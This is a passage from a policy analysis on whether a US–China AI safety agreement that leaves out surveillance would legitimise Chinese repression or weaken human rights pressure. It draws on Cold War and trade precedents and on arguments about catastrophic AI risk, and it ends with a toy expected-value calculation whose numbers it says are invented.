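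Other governments had reasons to support Beijing before any AI talks. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against debating a UN report on abuses in Xinjiang. Many of the governments that sided with China have close economic ties to it or object on principle to scrutiny of individual countries. An agreement between Washington and Beijing on pathogens would not change either of these reasons.

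China can also gain recognition in AI without Washington. *“中国方案”引领全球人工智能治理* (2026), a July commentary from the state broadcaster CCTV, claimed that international opinion saw China as a responsible major power. It cited the signing of an agreement to create a World AI Cooperation Organization and Xi's offer of 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. A government in Africa or Southeast Asia would probably care more about such offers than about a hotline between two other countries.

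An agreement could still matter in international bodies if China used it as a precedent. Its diplomats might argue, for example, that even the United States now discusses AI without bringing up surveillance, and that a UN committee should do the same. The argument would have no legal force, but delegates who already wanted to avoid the subject might use it as an excuse.

### The Helsinki Final Act

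Critics made a similar charge against the Helsinki Final Act, a political commitment signed on 1 August 1975 by the leaders of 35 states, including the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and nearly all of Europe. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, mainly wanted the West to accept the borders that the Second World War had left in Eastern Europe. The signatories agreed to treat those borders as inviolable, though they allowed peaceful changes by agreement, and they ruled out intervention in other states' internal affairs.

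The *Wall Street Journal* urged President Gerald Ford not to go to Helsinki. Ronald Reagan, who was preparing to challenge him for the presidency, opposed the Helsinki agreement, and the exiled writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn called it a betrayal of Eastern Europe. Before he left, Ford said that the United States had never recognised the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania and was not doing so now, but this did little to calm his critics. American negotiators could attach a similar unilateral statement of non-endorsement to an AI agreement.

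But Western diplomats, with the West Europeans in the lead, had also obtained a principle on respect for human rights and a group of promises on family reunification, travel and access to information. Every government undertook to publish the text, and *Pravda*, the Soviet party's newspaper, printed it in full. In his 2001 book *The Helsinki Effect*, Daniel Thomas sets out what followed:

1. Dissidents used the published promises to present their demands as a request that the government keep its word. The physicist Yuri Orlov founded a monitoring group in Moscow in May 1976, and the authors of Charter 77 in Czechoslovakia cited the Final Act the following January.
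2. They sent evidence of abuses to Western governments and campaigners. The US Congress set up its own commission to monitor compliance.
3. Review conferences, beginning in Belgrade in 1977, gave Western diplomats regular occasions to raise those cases.
4. Human rights became part of East–West relations, which in Thomas's account made repression more costly and influenced the reforms of Mikhail Gorbachev.

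Sarah Snyder's 2011 book *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War* supports much of this by tracing how activists and officials worked together across borders.

Other historians give Helsinki little credit for the end of communist rule. Stephen Kotkin's *Uncivil Society* (2009) argues that the communist establishments brought themselves down through debt and incompetence, and that organised opposition outside Poland was tiny. Archie Brown's *The Gorbachev Factor* (1996) gives most weight to Gorbachev's own choices. Dissidents also fared badly at first. Soviet police arrested Orlov in 1977, and by September 1982 his group had so few members still free that it disbanded. Thomas can answer that Helsinki's effects were slow and indirect, but this makes them harder to separate from everything else that weakened the Soviet bloc in the 1980s.

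Both sides of the AI debate can cite this case. Supporters of an agreement that omits surveillance can point out that the Final Act gave Moscow more than such an omission would give Beijing, because it included language Moscow had sought on frontiers and non-intervention. They can add that Soviet control of Eastern Europe still ended within fifteen years. Predictions that signing the Act would entrench repression were wrong, or at least greatly exaggerated.

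Critics can reply that dissidents benefited from the human rights provisions of the 1975 Helsinki Final Act, and that a silent AI agreement would have none. Beijing would get the ceremony, but people in China would get no promise to quote. Even self-serving official publicity can remind people of rights. *Call Me By Your Name* (Gruffydd-Jones 2025) argues that Chinese propaganda about American racism may draw attention to human rights norms that the party normally censors. Coverage of an agreement on pathogens would not do that. The critics' reading of the precedent is the better one, because it identifies the provisions as what helped dissidents. The Soviet–American arms treaties of the period, which also omitted human rights, are closer in form to a silent AI agreement.

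China's history makes it doubtful that human rights language would have the same effect there. In December 2008 Chinese intellectuals published Charter 08, modelled on Charter 77. It noted that China had signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Police detained Liu Xiaobo, a leading drafter, shortly before the charter appeared, and a court sentenced him to 11 years in prison. Citing China's international commitment did not protect the dissidents, and AI surveillance would now make it easier for the police to identify a similar group before it published anything.

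### What an AI agreement would add

Any gain in standing has to be measured against what Beijing would have without the agreement. In 2026, Xi and Trump met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times reported that the trade consultations, which included the September AI dialogue, also covered tariff cuts and new councils on trade and investment. Without the AI item, Xi would still have had the White House welcome and the other seven items on China's list of outcomes.

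For this reason, polls taken before and after the September visit could not have isolated the effect of AI, but an experiment could. Researchers could show every respondent the same report of a state visit, add a paragraph on an AI agreement for a random half, and then ask everyone about the government and its surveillance. They could also test the objection directly by varying whether the agreement mentioned human rights. In China they would have to ask about surveillance very carefully, but they could run the full experiment in third countries and democracies.

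On present evidence, an agreement would probably add little to Beijing's standing with the Chinese public or most other governments. It would add more if it created a permanent body with yearly meetings that Chinese officials could host and chair. The effect would also depend on when the leaders signed. After the army killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989, Washington publicly suspended high-level contacts. President George H. W. Bush secretly sent his national security adviser to Beijing a month later and was heavily criticized when the trip became known. An AI agreement signed during such a freeze would help Beijing far more than one signed as part of a routine state visit.

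## Whether a separate AI agreement weakens pressure over human rights

The leverage premise combines two claims. The first is that Beijing would make human rights concessions if an AI agreement depended on them, so a democracy that signs without asking for them wastes an opportunity. The second is that a government that wants the agreement will reduce other pressure on China by shelving sanctions, loosening export rules or keeping quiet about abuses. The trade disputes of the Cold War and the 1990s are the best evidence on the first claim. A dispute over climate talks in 2021 and the summits of 2026 are more relevant to the second.

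### Trade for emigration: the Jackson–Vanik amendment

In August 1972 the Soviet government began charging educated emigrants a fee that could reach tens of thousands of dollars. It fell mainly on Jews who wanted to leave for Israel. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik responded with an amendment to an American trade bill. The amendment denied normal tariffs and government credits to communist countries that refused their citizens the right to emigrate or charged them more than a nominal fee. Pregelj (2005), in *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment*, notes that the amendment mentions fundamental human rights in its opening words but sets conditions only on emigration.

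The threat worked before the amendment became law. Moscow had just negotiated a trade agreement that promised it normal tariffs, and it stopped collecting the fee in late 1972, according to Pregelj, or in March 1973, according to Korey's *Jackson-Vanik*. Korey took part in the Jewish organisations' deliberations and strongly favours the amendment, but he also describes the haggling that followed. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, suggested 45,000 Jewish emigrants a year, three senators wanted 75,000, and in October 1974 Jackson announced a benchmark of 60,000.

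Congress backed Jackson by large margins. The House voted 319 to 80 in December 1973 to deny credits to countries that restricted emigration. A year later the Senate voted 88 to 0 to let the president waive the conditions, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 93rd Congress > Senate > Vote 1103*. It then passed the final bill 72 to 4, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 93rd Congress > Senate > Vote 1138*. Between the two Senate votes, the Soviet news agency published a letter in which Gromyko denied having given any assurances. In January 1975 Moscow abandoned the trade agreement.

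Korey blames a different law, which capped American credits at $300 million over four years when Moscow wanted more than $1 billion over three. More than 100 Soviet Jews also blamed the credit limit in a letter that JTA, a Jewish news agency, reported at the time. If they were right, Moscow was willing to tolerate the condition until Congress reduced what it offered in return.

Emigration then fell, recovered, collapsed and finally soared. These figures come from Korey, JTA and Perkovich (1988), in *U.S. Can Aid Soviet Jews by Lifting a Dubious Law*:

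| Year | Jewish emigrants | Relations with Washington |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 34,733 | Congress is debating the amendment |
| 1974 | 20,628 | Passage looks increasingly likely |
| 1975 | 13,221 | The amendment is law and the trade agreement is dead |
| 1979 | 51,320 | Moscow wants the Senate to ratify an arms treaty |
| 1984 | 896 | Relations are close to their worst |
| 1987 | 8,155 | The two governments conclude a missile treaty |
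| 1990 | 213,000 | Mikhail Gorbachev has largely opened the borders |

Perkovich concluded that the amendment had failed, since emigration averaged only 12,814 a year from 1975 to 1986. He conceded that the 1973 Middle East war and rising Soviet oil income also explained part of the early fall in emigration. But a 2002 *Washington Post* article republished by the Carnegie Endowment ranked the amendment among Congress's most successful foreign policy ideas of the Cold War. Too much else changed at the same time to tell from the yearly figures whether the amendment worked.

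However, Korey and Perkovich give almost the same explanation for the 1979 peak in emigration, which is that Moscow wanted the Senate to ratify SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. SALT II had no emigration clause, but the senators who would vote on it cared about emigration. A security agreement can therefore give some leverage over human rights without mentioning them, if a legislature has to approve it. An AI agreement made as a political commitment would lack this source of leverage because it wouldn't need that approval.

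Conditions also worked better on smaller countries. Hungary gave written assurances about emigration and received normal tariffs in 1978. Romania accepted the same bargain in 1975 but renounced it in 1988. Both governments badly wanted trade, and Washington could check compliance by counting emigrants. Limits on surveillance would be far harder to verify, and Beijing regards surveillance as necessary to the party's survival.

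According to Perkovich, Jackson's aide Richard Perle wanted to undermine the thaw with Moscow, and he first drafted a version of the amendment that would have obstructed the trade agreement without mentioning emigration. The emigration version suited him whether or not Moscow gave in. A demand for a surveillance clause could attract a similar coalition, in which some members want the clause and others hope Beijing will refuse it.

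### China's trade status and the commission of 2000

The amendment also covered China, which received its first waiver in October 1979. Emigration was no obstacle. Jimmy Carter said that when he raised the subject with Deng Xiaoping that year, Deng offered to send him ten million people. But the president had to renew the waiver every year, and after the killings of June 1989, each renewal became a debate about China's whole human rights record.

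Congress never blocked a renewal. Pregelj records that the House passed resolutions against it in 1990, 1991 and 1992, but the Senate passed none of them. In 1992 Congress passed two bills restricting China's trade status, but President George H. W. Bush vetoed both. The yearly threat still had some effect. In May 1990, shortly before Bush's decision, Beijing announced the release of 211 people it had detained over the protests.

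President Bill Clinton then ran the most direct test of whether conditions would work on China. In May 1993 he ordered that renewal of China's trade status the following year would depend on "overall, significant progress" in human rights, including the treatment of prisoners and the protection of Tibet's heritage. Beijing made a few concessions but refused the rest, and police detained Wei Jingsheng again weeks after an American human rights official had met him. American companies lobbied hard for renewal. In May 1994 Clinton conceded that China had not made the progress he required, but he renewed its status and stopped tying renewal to human rights.

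Chinese leaders had correctly bet that Washington would not give up the trade. They could make the same bet about an AI agreement, because a president who says the agreement would prevent a catastrophe cannot easily threaten to withdraw from it over another issue.

In 2000 Congress gave up the annual review so that American companies could benefit from China's entry into the World Trade Organization. The House approved permanent normal trade relations 237 to 197, with Democrats voting 138 to 73 against (LaRocque, *House of Representatives Passes China PNTR Bill*). The Senate then approved it 83 to 15 (La Rocque, *Senate Passes China PNTR Bill with 83-15 vote*).

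Representatives Sander Levin and Douglas Bereuter added a Congressional-Executive Commission on China to the bill on permanent normal trade relations (PNTR) with China to win over doubters. Supporters in both parties credited the commission with gaining vital votes, according to *House OKs PNTR; Senate Vote Looms* (Cohen, 2000). Pete Stark, a Democrat who opposed the bill, called the commission "a fig leaf".

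The law, which the commission reproduces in the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Legislative Mandate*, gives it 23 members: nine from each chamber and five from the executive branch. The commission must:

- monitor China's conduct against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights;
- keep lists of people believed to be victims of persecution;
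- report every year to the president and Congress, with recommendations if it wishes.

It can also issue subpoenas if two-thirds of the members voting agree, but it cannot impose sanctions, stop a shipment or reopen the trade decision. Beijing still objected, and News On 6 quoted a trade ministry spokesman who said that parts of the bill were "intended for interfering in the internal affairs of China".

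Stark was right that the commission had no power to replace the annual vote, but China had never lost its trade status through that vote. The commission also built up staff and records that legislators could use long after the trade debate ended. In March 2020 it published a staff report on forced labour in Xinjiang. The same day, its chairman, Jim McGovern, and cochairman, Marco Rubio, introduced the bill that became the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act.

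The executive branch has shown less interest. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) lists the executive members only as "To Be Appointed". The legislators kept working without them, and the commission's *119th Congress* page records hearings, a bill to sanction those responsible for abuses against Uyghurs, and a letter asking Trump to raise the cases of detained Americans with Xi.

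### The climate dispute of 2021

The closest precedent for a separate AI track is climate diplomacy. There too, American officials sought China's help against a shared danger and promised that human rights would not suffer. In January 2021 John Kerry, President Joe Biden's climate envoy, called climate a "stand-alone issue" and said that Washington would never make concessions in its other disputes with China in exchange for progress on climate. Beijing rejected the separation, and that September Foreign Minister Wang Yi told Kerry that climate cooperation was an oasis that the surrounding desert could swallow.

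In July more than 40 progressive American groups, including the Sunrise Movement and the Union of Concerned Scientists, urged Biden and Congress to "eschew the dominant antagonistic approach" to China for the sake of the climate. Uyghur advocates replied that Washington must not stay silent about their people in exchange for climate cooperation. They also argued that the two issues could not be separated, because Xinjiang supplied much of the world's solar industry. Laura Murphy and Nyrola Elimä of Sheffield Hallam University had estimated in May that the region made about 45 per cent of the world's solar-grade polysilicon, and they had found evidence of forced labour in the supply chain.

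Kerry's remarks made the critics more suspicious. When asked in September how he weighed climate against human rights, he answered that "life is always full of tough choices". At the Glasgow climate conference in November, a reporter asked whether he had raised forced labour with the Chinese. Kerry said the United States had made its position clear but that the subject was "not my lane".

Separate tracks require a negotiator to keep to his own subject while someone else works on the other. In 2021, while American diplomats negotiated with China over climate, Congress acted on human rights. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act presumes that any product made wholly or partly in Xinjiang involves forced labour, and bars it from the United States unless the importer can prove otherwise with clear and convincing evidence. The House passed one version by 428 to 1 on 8 December 2021. Both chambers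 agreed on a compromise the following week, and Biden signed it on 23 December, six weeks after the United States and China issued a joint climate declaration in Glasgow.

Some evidence suggests that the administration tried to slow or narrow the act. The *Washington Post* columnist Josh Rogin reported that Deputy Secretary of State Wendy Sherman had told Senator Jeff Merkley, one of the act's sponsors, that the administration preferred a more targeted approach. The White House denied lobbying against the bill. Republican critics suspected that climate was the real reason, and the administration did want cheap solar panels. But Sherman's reported argument was about working with allies. The timing also counts against the suspicion, because an earlier version had passed the House 406 to 3 in September 2020 and failed in the Senate before Kerry took office.

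The final act was a little weaker than the House version. It dropped a requirement that companies disclose certain dealings in Xinjiang to the securities regulator, and it took effect after 180 days, compared with 120 in the House version and 300 in the Senate's. The disclosure requirement would have affected far more companies than solar importers, so business lobbying is a likelier explanation for its removal than climate diplomacy. The act kept its central presumption, and officials later made polysilicon one of the first priorities for enforcement. Climate cooperation may have delayed the act by some weeks, but there is little sign that it had much more effect.

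The act did not wreck the climate talks either. They continued until August 2022, when Beijing suspended them over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

### Sanctions, chips and statements in 2025 and 2026

American pressure on China has clearly weakened since 2025. The difficulty is deciding how much of this, if any, results from AI talks.

| Date | Change | What was happening at the time |
|---|---|---|
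| July 2025 | Washington agrees to let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China | Trade talks and lobbying by Nvidia; no AI dialogue |
| November 2025 | Washington suspends for a year a rule extending export bans to subsidiaries of blacklisted firms | Trade truce covering tariffs and rare earths; no AI dialogue |
| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the more powerful H200 | Trade truce; no AI dialogue |
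| May 2026 | Washington clears about ten Chinese firms to buy H200s | Beijing summit, which covers trade, chips and AI |

Washington had AI talks to protect only when it made the last of these changes. The *Financial Times* also reported in December 2025 that Washington had dropped a plan to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over hacking, to avoid endangering the trade truce. That plan did not concern human rights, but the ministry is one of the agencies that rights advocates most want punished.

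It is less clear whether the May licences for H200 chips were connected to the AI talks. The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* reported that Trump had discussed both guardrails and H200s with Xi, and that chips and rare earths were part of the same negotiation. Washington had cleared the buyers shortly before the leaders met. However, no source describes the licences as granted in exchange for an AI dialogue, and Trump had decided to allow the sales five months earlier.

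Critics of the chip sales mostly blame Trump's dealings with Xi and Nvidia, not the AI dialogue. When Xi came to Washington in September, Senator Chuck Schumer called Trump the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls", according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Schumer complained that China would win the AI race. The White House replied that its controls were the most rigorous in modern history and that the Biden administration had let critical technologies flow overseas.

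Official statements changed too. The White House said that Biden had raised abuses in Xinjiang, Tibet and Hong Kong at the 2023 Woodside meeting, which led to the first AI talks. After Trump met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, the White House published a long account of their trade deal that did not mention human rights, although no AI dialogue was under way. Its fact sheet on the May 2026 summit did not mention them either. The change of president and the trade truce explain much better than AI does why Washington stopped criticising repression.

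Pressure over human rights may still soften. The September dialogue took place within trade consultations, and Bessent speaks for the administration on both trade and AI. Chinese officials raised American restrictions in Geneva and will probably do so again. If the same few officials are responsible for soybeans, rare earths, chips and AI incidents, they will be tempted to trade one for another, and no one in the talks represents human rights.

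### Symbolic approval and material help

Signing an agreement on pathogens might make Chinese surveillance look a little more acceptable. But the critics have much stronger evidence that selling processors, cloud services and software can make the surveillance work better.

*China's Technogenocide*, a 2026 report by Cota, Elkins and colleagues for the Campaign for Uyghurs, traces American components in the surveillance systems used in Xinjiang. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from cameras, checkpoints, phones and home visits and flags people for investigation or detention. According to the report, the platform runs on Intel processors and Nvidia's T4 chips. A computing centre in Urumqi, the regional capital, also used Nvidia and Intel hardware and could reportedly connect to 10,000 video feeds and analyse 1,000 of them at once.

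Export controls miss much of this trade. The American government does not treat renting computing power over the internet as an export, so Chinese firms have been able to use foreign data centres to access chips they could not buy. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule to restrict the training of some advanced models this way. The rule did not mention surveillance or human rights, and the Trump administration withdrew it that May.

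Cota and colleagues go further and argue, less convincingly, that withholding chips could significantly delay and disrupt the repression. Their evidence is a 2023 estimate that China's most advanced chips were four to five years behind those of foreign rivals. The T4 dates from 2018, so a police force could fall several years behind and still recognise faces. Their report also gets at least one date wrong, placing Nvidia's H20 in patrol drones in 2022, before the company had released that chip. There is good evidence that American technology has helped Chinese police, but it is less clear how much they would lose without new supplies.

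Washington has already tried to cut some of these supplies on human rights grounds. In October 2019 the first Trump administration barred several of China's leading AI and surveillance companies from buying American technology. Meng and Dai's *How AI and human rights have been dragged into the US-China tech war* says the move caught Chinese policymakers off guard. One of the companies was iFlyTek, which ASPI found was still supplying police, courts and prisons six years later.

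Under the H200 licences, each cleared firm may buy up to 75,000 chips, an American laboratory must verify every shipment, and buyers must certify that they will not use the chips for military purposes. The conditions that The Next Web lists do not include a promise to keep the chips from the police. The cleared buyers include Alibaba and Tencent, and Tencent sells censorship tools. So far the material effect has been small. No chips had shipped by the end of the May summit, and Roll Call reported that H200 sales in China made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter.

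An older gap dates from 2018, when Congress barred Americans from supporting foreign military intelligence agencies but not civilian ones. In 2022 it passed a measure to strengthen the controls. According to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers urge Trump to ban Americans from aiding Chinese security agencies* (2026), the government had still not finished the necessary rules in August 2026. Senators Ron Wyden and John Cornyn wrote that foreign intelligence agencies in many countries could still legally buy advanced American surveillance and AI technology. Two administrations had left the rules unfinished, and for most of that time neither was holding AI talks with Beijing.

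A critic who wants to reduce repression would therefore do more by closing these gaps than by adding a sentence about surveillance to an AI agreement. The agreement would conflict with that aim only if it promised China technology or limited export controls, and negotiators can leave both out.

### When a parallel track has been real

Governments that separate human rights from another negotiation nearly always promise to pursue them by other means. When Clinton stopped tying trade with China to human rights in 1994, he announced a new human rights strategy that included voluntary principles for American companies there, but little came of them. The 2022 measure on security agencies is a law, but until officials write the rules to implement it, it protects people in China no better than a promise would.

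The forced-labour act is the strongest example of a parallel track that worked, at least as pressure. It puts the burden of proof on importers and binds customs officers whatever the climate envoy or the president would prefer. Since June 2022 they have stopped thousands of shipments. It is much less certain that the act has freed many workers in Xinjiang, because factories can send their goods to other markets.

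Congress has also replaced an old human rights condition with a new human rights law in a single bill. Russia had complied with the emigration terms of Jackson–Vanik since 1994, but legislators kept it under the amendment for years because of disputes over poultry, Iraq and other matters. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Reassessing the Jackson-Vanik Amendment* quotes a business representative who admitted that "we have moved the goalpost". Congress released Russia from the amendment in 2012, by 365 to 43 in the House and 92 to 4 in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Permanent Normal Trade Relations (PNTR) Status for Russia and U.S.-Russian Economic Ties*. The same bill contained the Magnitsky Act, which sanctioned Russians responsible for the death of the tax adviser Sergei Magnitsky and for other abuses. A later law allowed similar sanctions worldwide, and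 in July 2020 the United States used it against Chen Quanguo, then the Communist Party's leader in Xinjiang.

In these successful cases, legislators wrote the pressure into law, and officials outside the main negotiation enforced it. The China commission could investigate without the president's help, but it had to persuade Congress to act, and nearly twenty years passed between its creation and its forced-labour bill.

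No equivalent law accompanies the AI dialogue that began in September 2026. If an administration told critics that it would deal with surveillance separately, they could ask it to do three things before signing, all possible without Beijing's consent: finish the rules on foreign security agencies, bring rented computing power under export controls, and add police use to the H200 certification.

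## Whether preventing a catastrophe justifies leaving surveillance out

The objection also depends on the premise that the reduction in risk does not justify the harms, which supporters of an agreement mainly dispute. They can concede that an agreement would give Beijing some prestige and reduce democracies' leverage somewhat, and still want to sign because they expect it to save a great many lives.

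Some of the people most worried about AI count AI-enabled tyranny as a catastrophe. If they are right, an agreement that omitted surveillance would address some catastrophic risks but not this one.

### The necessity argument

Sunak gave a short version of the necessity argument when he defended inviting China to Bletchley. The full argument is that AI dangers cross borders, that people living under repression face them too, and that China would refuse any agreement that limited its internal security practices. If so, everyone needs an agreement, and the only one available is one that omits surveillance.

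There is good evidence that the dangers cross borders. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, argued that people could misuse a powerful model to cause catastrophic harm anywhere, whether it was built in San Francisco or Shenzhen. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, gave the example of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that is less reliable than American models at refusing requests for help with bioweapons. They also warned that a cyberattack that shut down much of China's manufacturing could disrupt the world economy as the COVID-19 pandemic did. Americans therefore have reason to want safer models and networks in China, regardless of how Beijing treats its citizens.

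The Future of Life Institute (2024), an American group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, extended the argument to the risk of humans losing control of AI. It called human control "as much a Chinese as a Western concern" and hoped that technical meetings would strengthen officials in Beijing who care about safety.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, takes the human rights side of the question more seriously than most supporters of an agreement do. His 2024 essay, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, describes competition with China as a "tragic dilemma". He thinks democracies protect human rights much better than autocracies, and he fears that AI could keep autocrats in power or produce an autocratic world government. But if humans lose control of a superintelligent system, he writes, "it won't matter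 what kind of political system one prefers". An AI-made pandemic would kill people in Xinjiang as well as in Washington, and the oppression of people in Xinjiang is no reason to leave them exposed to it.

Bengio also answered people who had asked him to stop discussing catastrophe because it drew attention away from present abuses. He pointed out that people rarely ask campaigners to stop working on climate change so that child labour gets more attention. His reply is fair for public debate, where people can discuss both subjects, but less convincing for a negotiation, where each demand makes agreement harder and diplomats have to choose between them.

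China would plausibly refuse limits on surveillance, but this is still an assumption. In *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, Singer (2024) expected Britain's review of its China policy to avoid human rights and recommended AI safety as a subject where the two countries' interests aligned. He also thought Britain should stay away from some AI issues, such as China's rule that generated content must reflect core socialist values. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) reported that a social media account linked to the state broadcaster had warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. A surveillance clause would add to that suspicion. But no government is known to have proposed such a clause to Beijing in AI talks, and China signed the cybercrime convention, which includes general human rights language.

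### How much an agreement would prevent

The strength of the necessity argument depends on how much protection an agreement would provide, which varies widely between proposals. Singer wants the two governments to begin by discussing how to test models for extreme risks, including how to organise teams that try to make a model misbehave. They would not share sensitive biological knowledge or the prompts they use to extract secrets. He rejects both a grand bargain and any deal in which the United States loosens chip controls in return for safety promises.

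A draft agreement from MIRI, the research group that fears human extinction, is at the other extreme. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek's R1 model used. Runs above 10²² operations would need approval and monitoring. The parties would track advanced chips, ban some AI research and, if sanctions failed, disrupt a project that was heading for superintelligence. *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* proposes a treaty between these extremes, with limits that apply only when a serious threat such as loss of control is close.

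A worldwide halt might remove much of the risk of extinction, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist. Talks on testing are far easier to obtain but would remove much less of the risk. Supporters sometimes cite the danger of extinction to defend an agreement that would barely reduce it. A hotline may well be worth having, but only the harm a hotline can prevent should be weighed against the risk of legitimizing repression.

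The shared interest that makes an agreement possible also reduces how much it would add, because each country already has reason to act without one. A July 2026 commentary from the Carnegie Endowment argues that binding agreements with real force are probably not achievable for now. It recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks for its own security, whatever the other does. If China would test its models for pathogen knowledge anyway, only the extra testing an agreement brings about counts in favor of that agreement. Singer can reply that neither government can contain some kinds of misuse alone and that exchanging test methods would speed up the work in both countries.

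A stronger agreement would also require more monitoring. Scher and colleagues propose that governments interview AI researchers, gather intelligence on them and run whistleblower programmes to confirm that nobody is doing forbidden work. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. They would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility.

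Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse these powers, but they expect a greater danger of tyranny without the halt, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They suggest keeping the powers narrow and under multilateral control. Their precedents are American, such as nuclear inspections and limits on publishing nuclear research. In China, however, the security services would probably do much of the monitoring, and a researcher they questioned would have no independent court to turn to.

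Scher and colleagues also argue that their research ban would prevent wider surveillance later. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given ability about threefold each year. At that rate, a task that takes 16 chips today would take one in about two and a half years, and eventually ordinary computers would be powerful enough to be dangerous. Governments might then want to monitor those too, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable. An agreement that limited chips but not research could therefore begin with little surveillance and need much more over time.

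### AI-enabled tyranny as a catastrophe

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published in January 2026, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei makes a detailed case for treating AI-enabled tyranny as a catastrophe. He notes that autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that there are limits to how cruel most people are willing to be. Powerful AI could remove that restraint. He imagines a system that reads the world's electronic communications and lists everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. It could detect disloyal groups as they formed and help the authorities break them up. With automated propaganda and armed drones as well, it might make a government almost impossible to overthrow.

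Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors he fears, ahead of democratic governments and AI companies, including his own. He thinks the Chinese people are the most likely victims and notes that they "have no voice in the actions of their government". He would call some uses of powerful AI for large-scale surveillance a crime against humanity.

Scher and colleagues list mass surveillance and police-state oppression among the dangers of AI, but they rank extinction higher because humanity could probably survive the others. Amodei's account suggests that a dictatorship nobody can overthrow would also be permanent. Bengio (2025), in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, counts concentrated power as a catastrophic risk alongside mass destruction by weak actors and loss of control. People within the AI safety movement therefore disagree about how to rank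 these dangers.

Amodei is "generally a skeptic" about international cooperation on AI and thinks nobody could persuade authoritarian countries to stop developing it. But he makes an exception for biological weapons, where he sees some chance of worldwide restraint because "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks". This is a narrow version of the necessity argument, and it supports an agreement much like one that omits surveillance. He recommends other measures against surveillance: refusing to sell China chips, passing laws against abuses in democracies, and building an international taboo. This is close to addressing surveillance on a parallel track, outside the safety agreement.

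Anthropic's *2028* (2026) focuses more on timing. In one of the two futures it describes, Washington tightens chip controls and stops Chinese companies from copying American models, and by 2028 the United States leads by 12 to 24 months. In the other, Chinese models are nearly as good as American ones, and authoritarian governments use the best systems to automate repression. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese AI experts in the meantime, but thinks these talks are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large. It calls building that lead a "fundamental prerequisite" for favourable terms with authoritarian states.

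A critic could use this to argue for waiting, since a stronger United States might obtain surveillance terms that it cannot get now. Anthropic does not make that argument. In its scenario where America leads, Washington gains leverage over AI governance, strategic competition and trade, but Anthropic does not include human rights among these areas. The company instead expects the lead to protect rights because American systems would embody democratic values and make repression harder for authoritarian states. It is unclear how this would help people in Xinjiang, where the police use Chinese systems.

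Anthropic sells AI models and would profit if its Chinese competitors fell behind. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of holding unquestioned beliefs and being unwilling to consider contrary evidence. This is a reason to be more careful with the claim that a lead must come first, but it doesn't discredit the company's description of repression, which ASPI and others document independently. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark considers trying to out-compete China harmful to American national security, whatever one's ethical preferences. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* finds it strange that Amodei wants new weapons for the United States because of a threat he thinks will fall mainly on Chinese people.

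Bengio and Amodei would also write different agreements. In comments to an American advisory committee, Bengio suggested that the United States and China promise not to use powerful AI to try to destabilise each other's governments. Amodei wants democracies to use AI to help their intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", which such a promise would presumably forbid. The promise would worry rights advocates more than an agreement that simply omitted surveillance. Beijing could describe an AI tool that helps Chinese citizens evade censorship as an attempt to destabilise its government, and could cite a text Washington had signed to support the complaint.

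### A toy calculation

A simple calculation shows where supporters and critics disagree. All the numbers in it are invented, and the units are arbitrary.

Let q1 be the chance of reaching a silent agreement and q2 the chance of reaching one with surveillance terms. R is the harm that either agreement would avert, L is the harm from legitimation if the agreement is silent, and S is the gain from the surveillance terms. If failed talks are worth nothing, the two strategies are worth:

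- silent agreement: q1(R − L)
- agreement with surveillance terms: q2(R + S)

Suppose q1 = 0.3, q2 = 0.05, R = 100 and S = 20. Seeking an agreement with surveillance terms is then worth 0.05 × 120 = 6. Seeking one without them is worth 0.3 × (100 − L), which is more than 6 if L is below 80. In general, seeking an agreement without surveillance terms is better if L is less than R − (q2/q1)(R + S).

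| Change to the starting numbers | The silent agreement is better while L is below |
|---|---|
| None | 80 |
| Beijing is more willing to accept surveillance terms (q2 = 0.15) | 40 |
| Beijing is almost as willing to accept them as silence (q2 = 0.25) | 0 |
| Even a silent agreement is unlikely (q1 = 0.1) | 40 |
| The terms would do far more good (S = 500) | 0 |
| The agreement is weaker or China often cheats (R = 50) | 38 |
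| The agreement is little more than a hotline (R = 10) | 5 |

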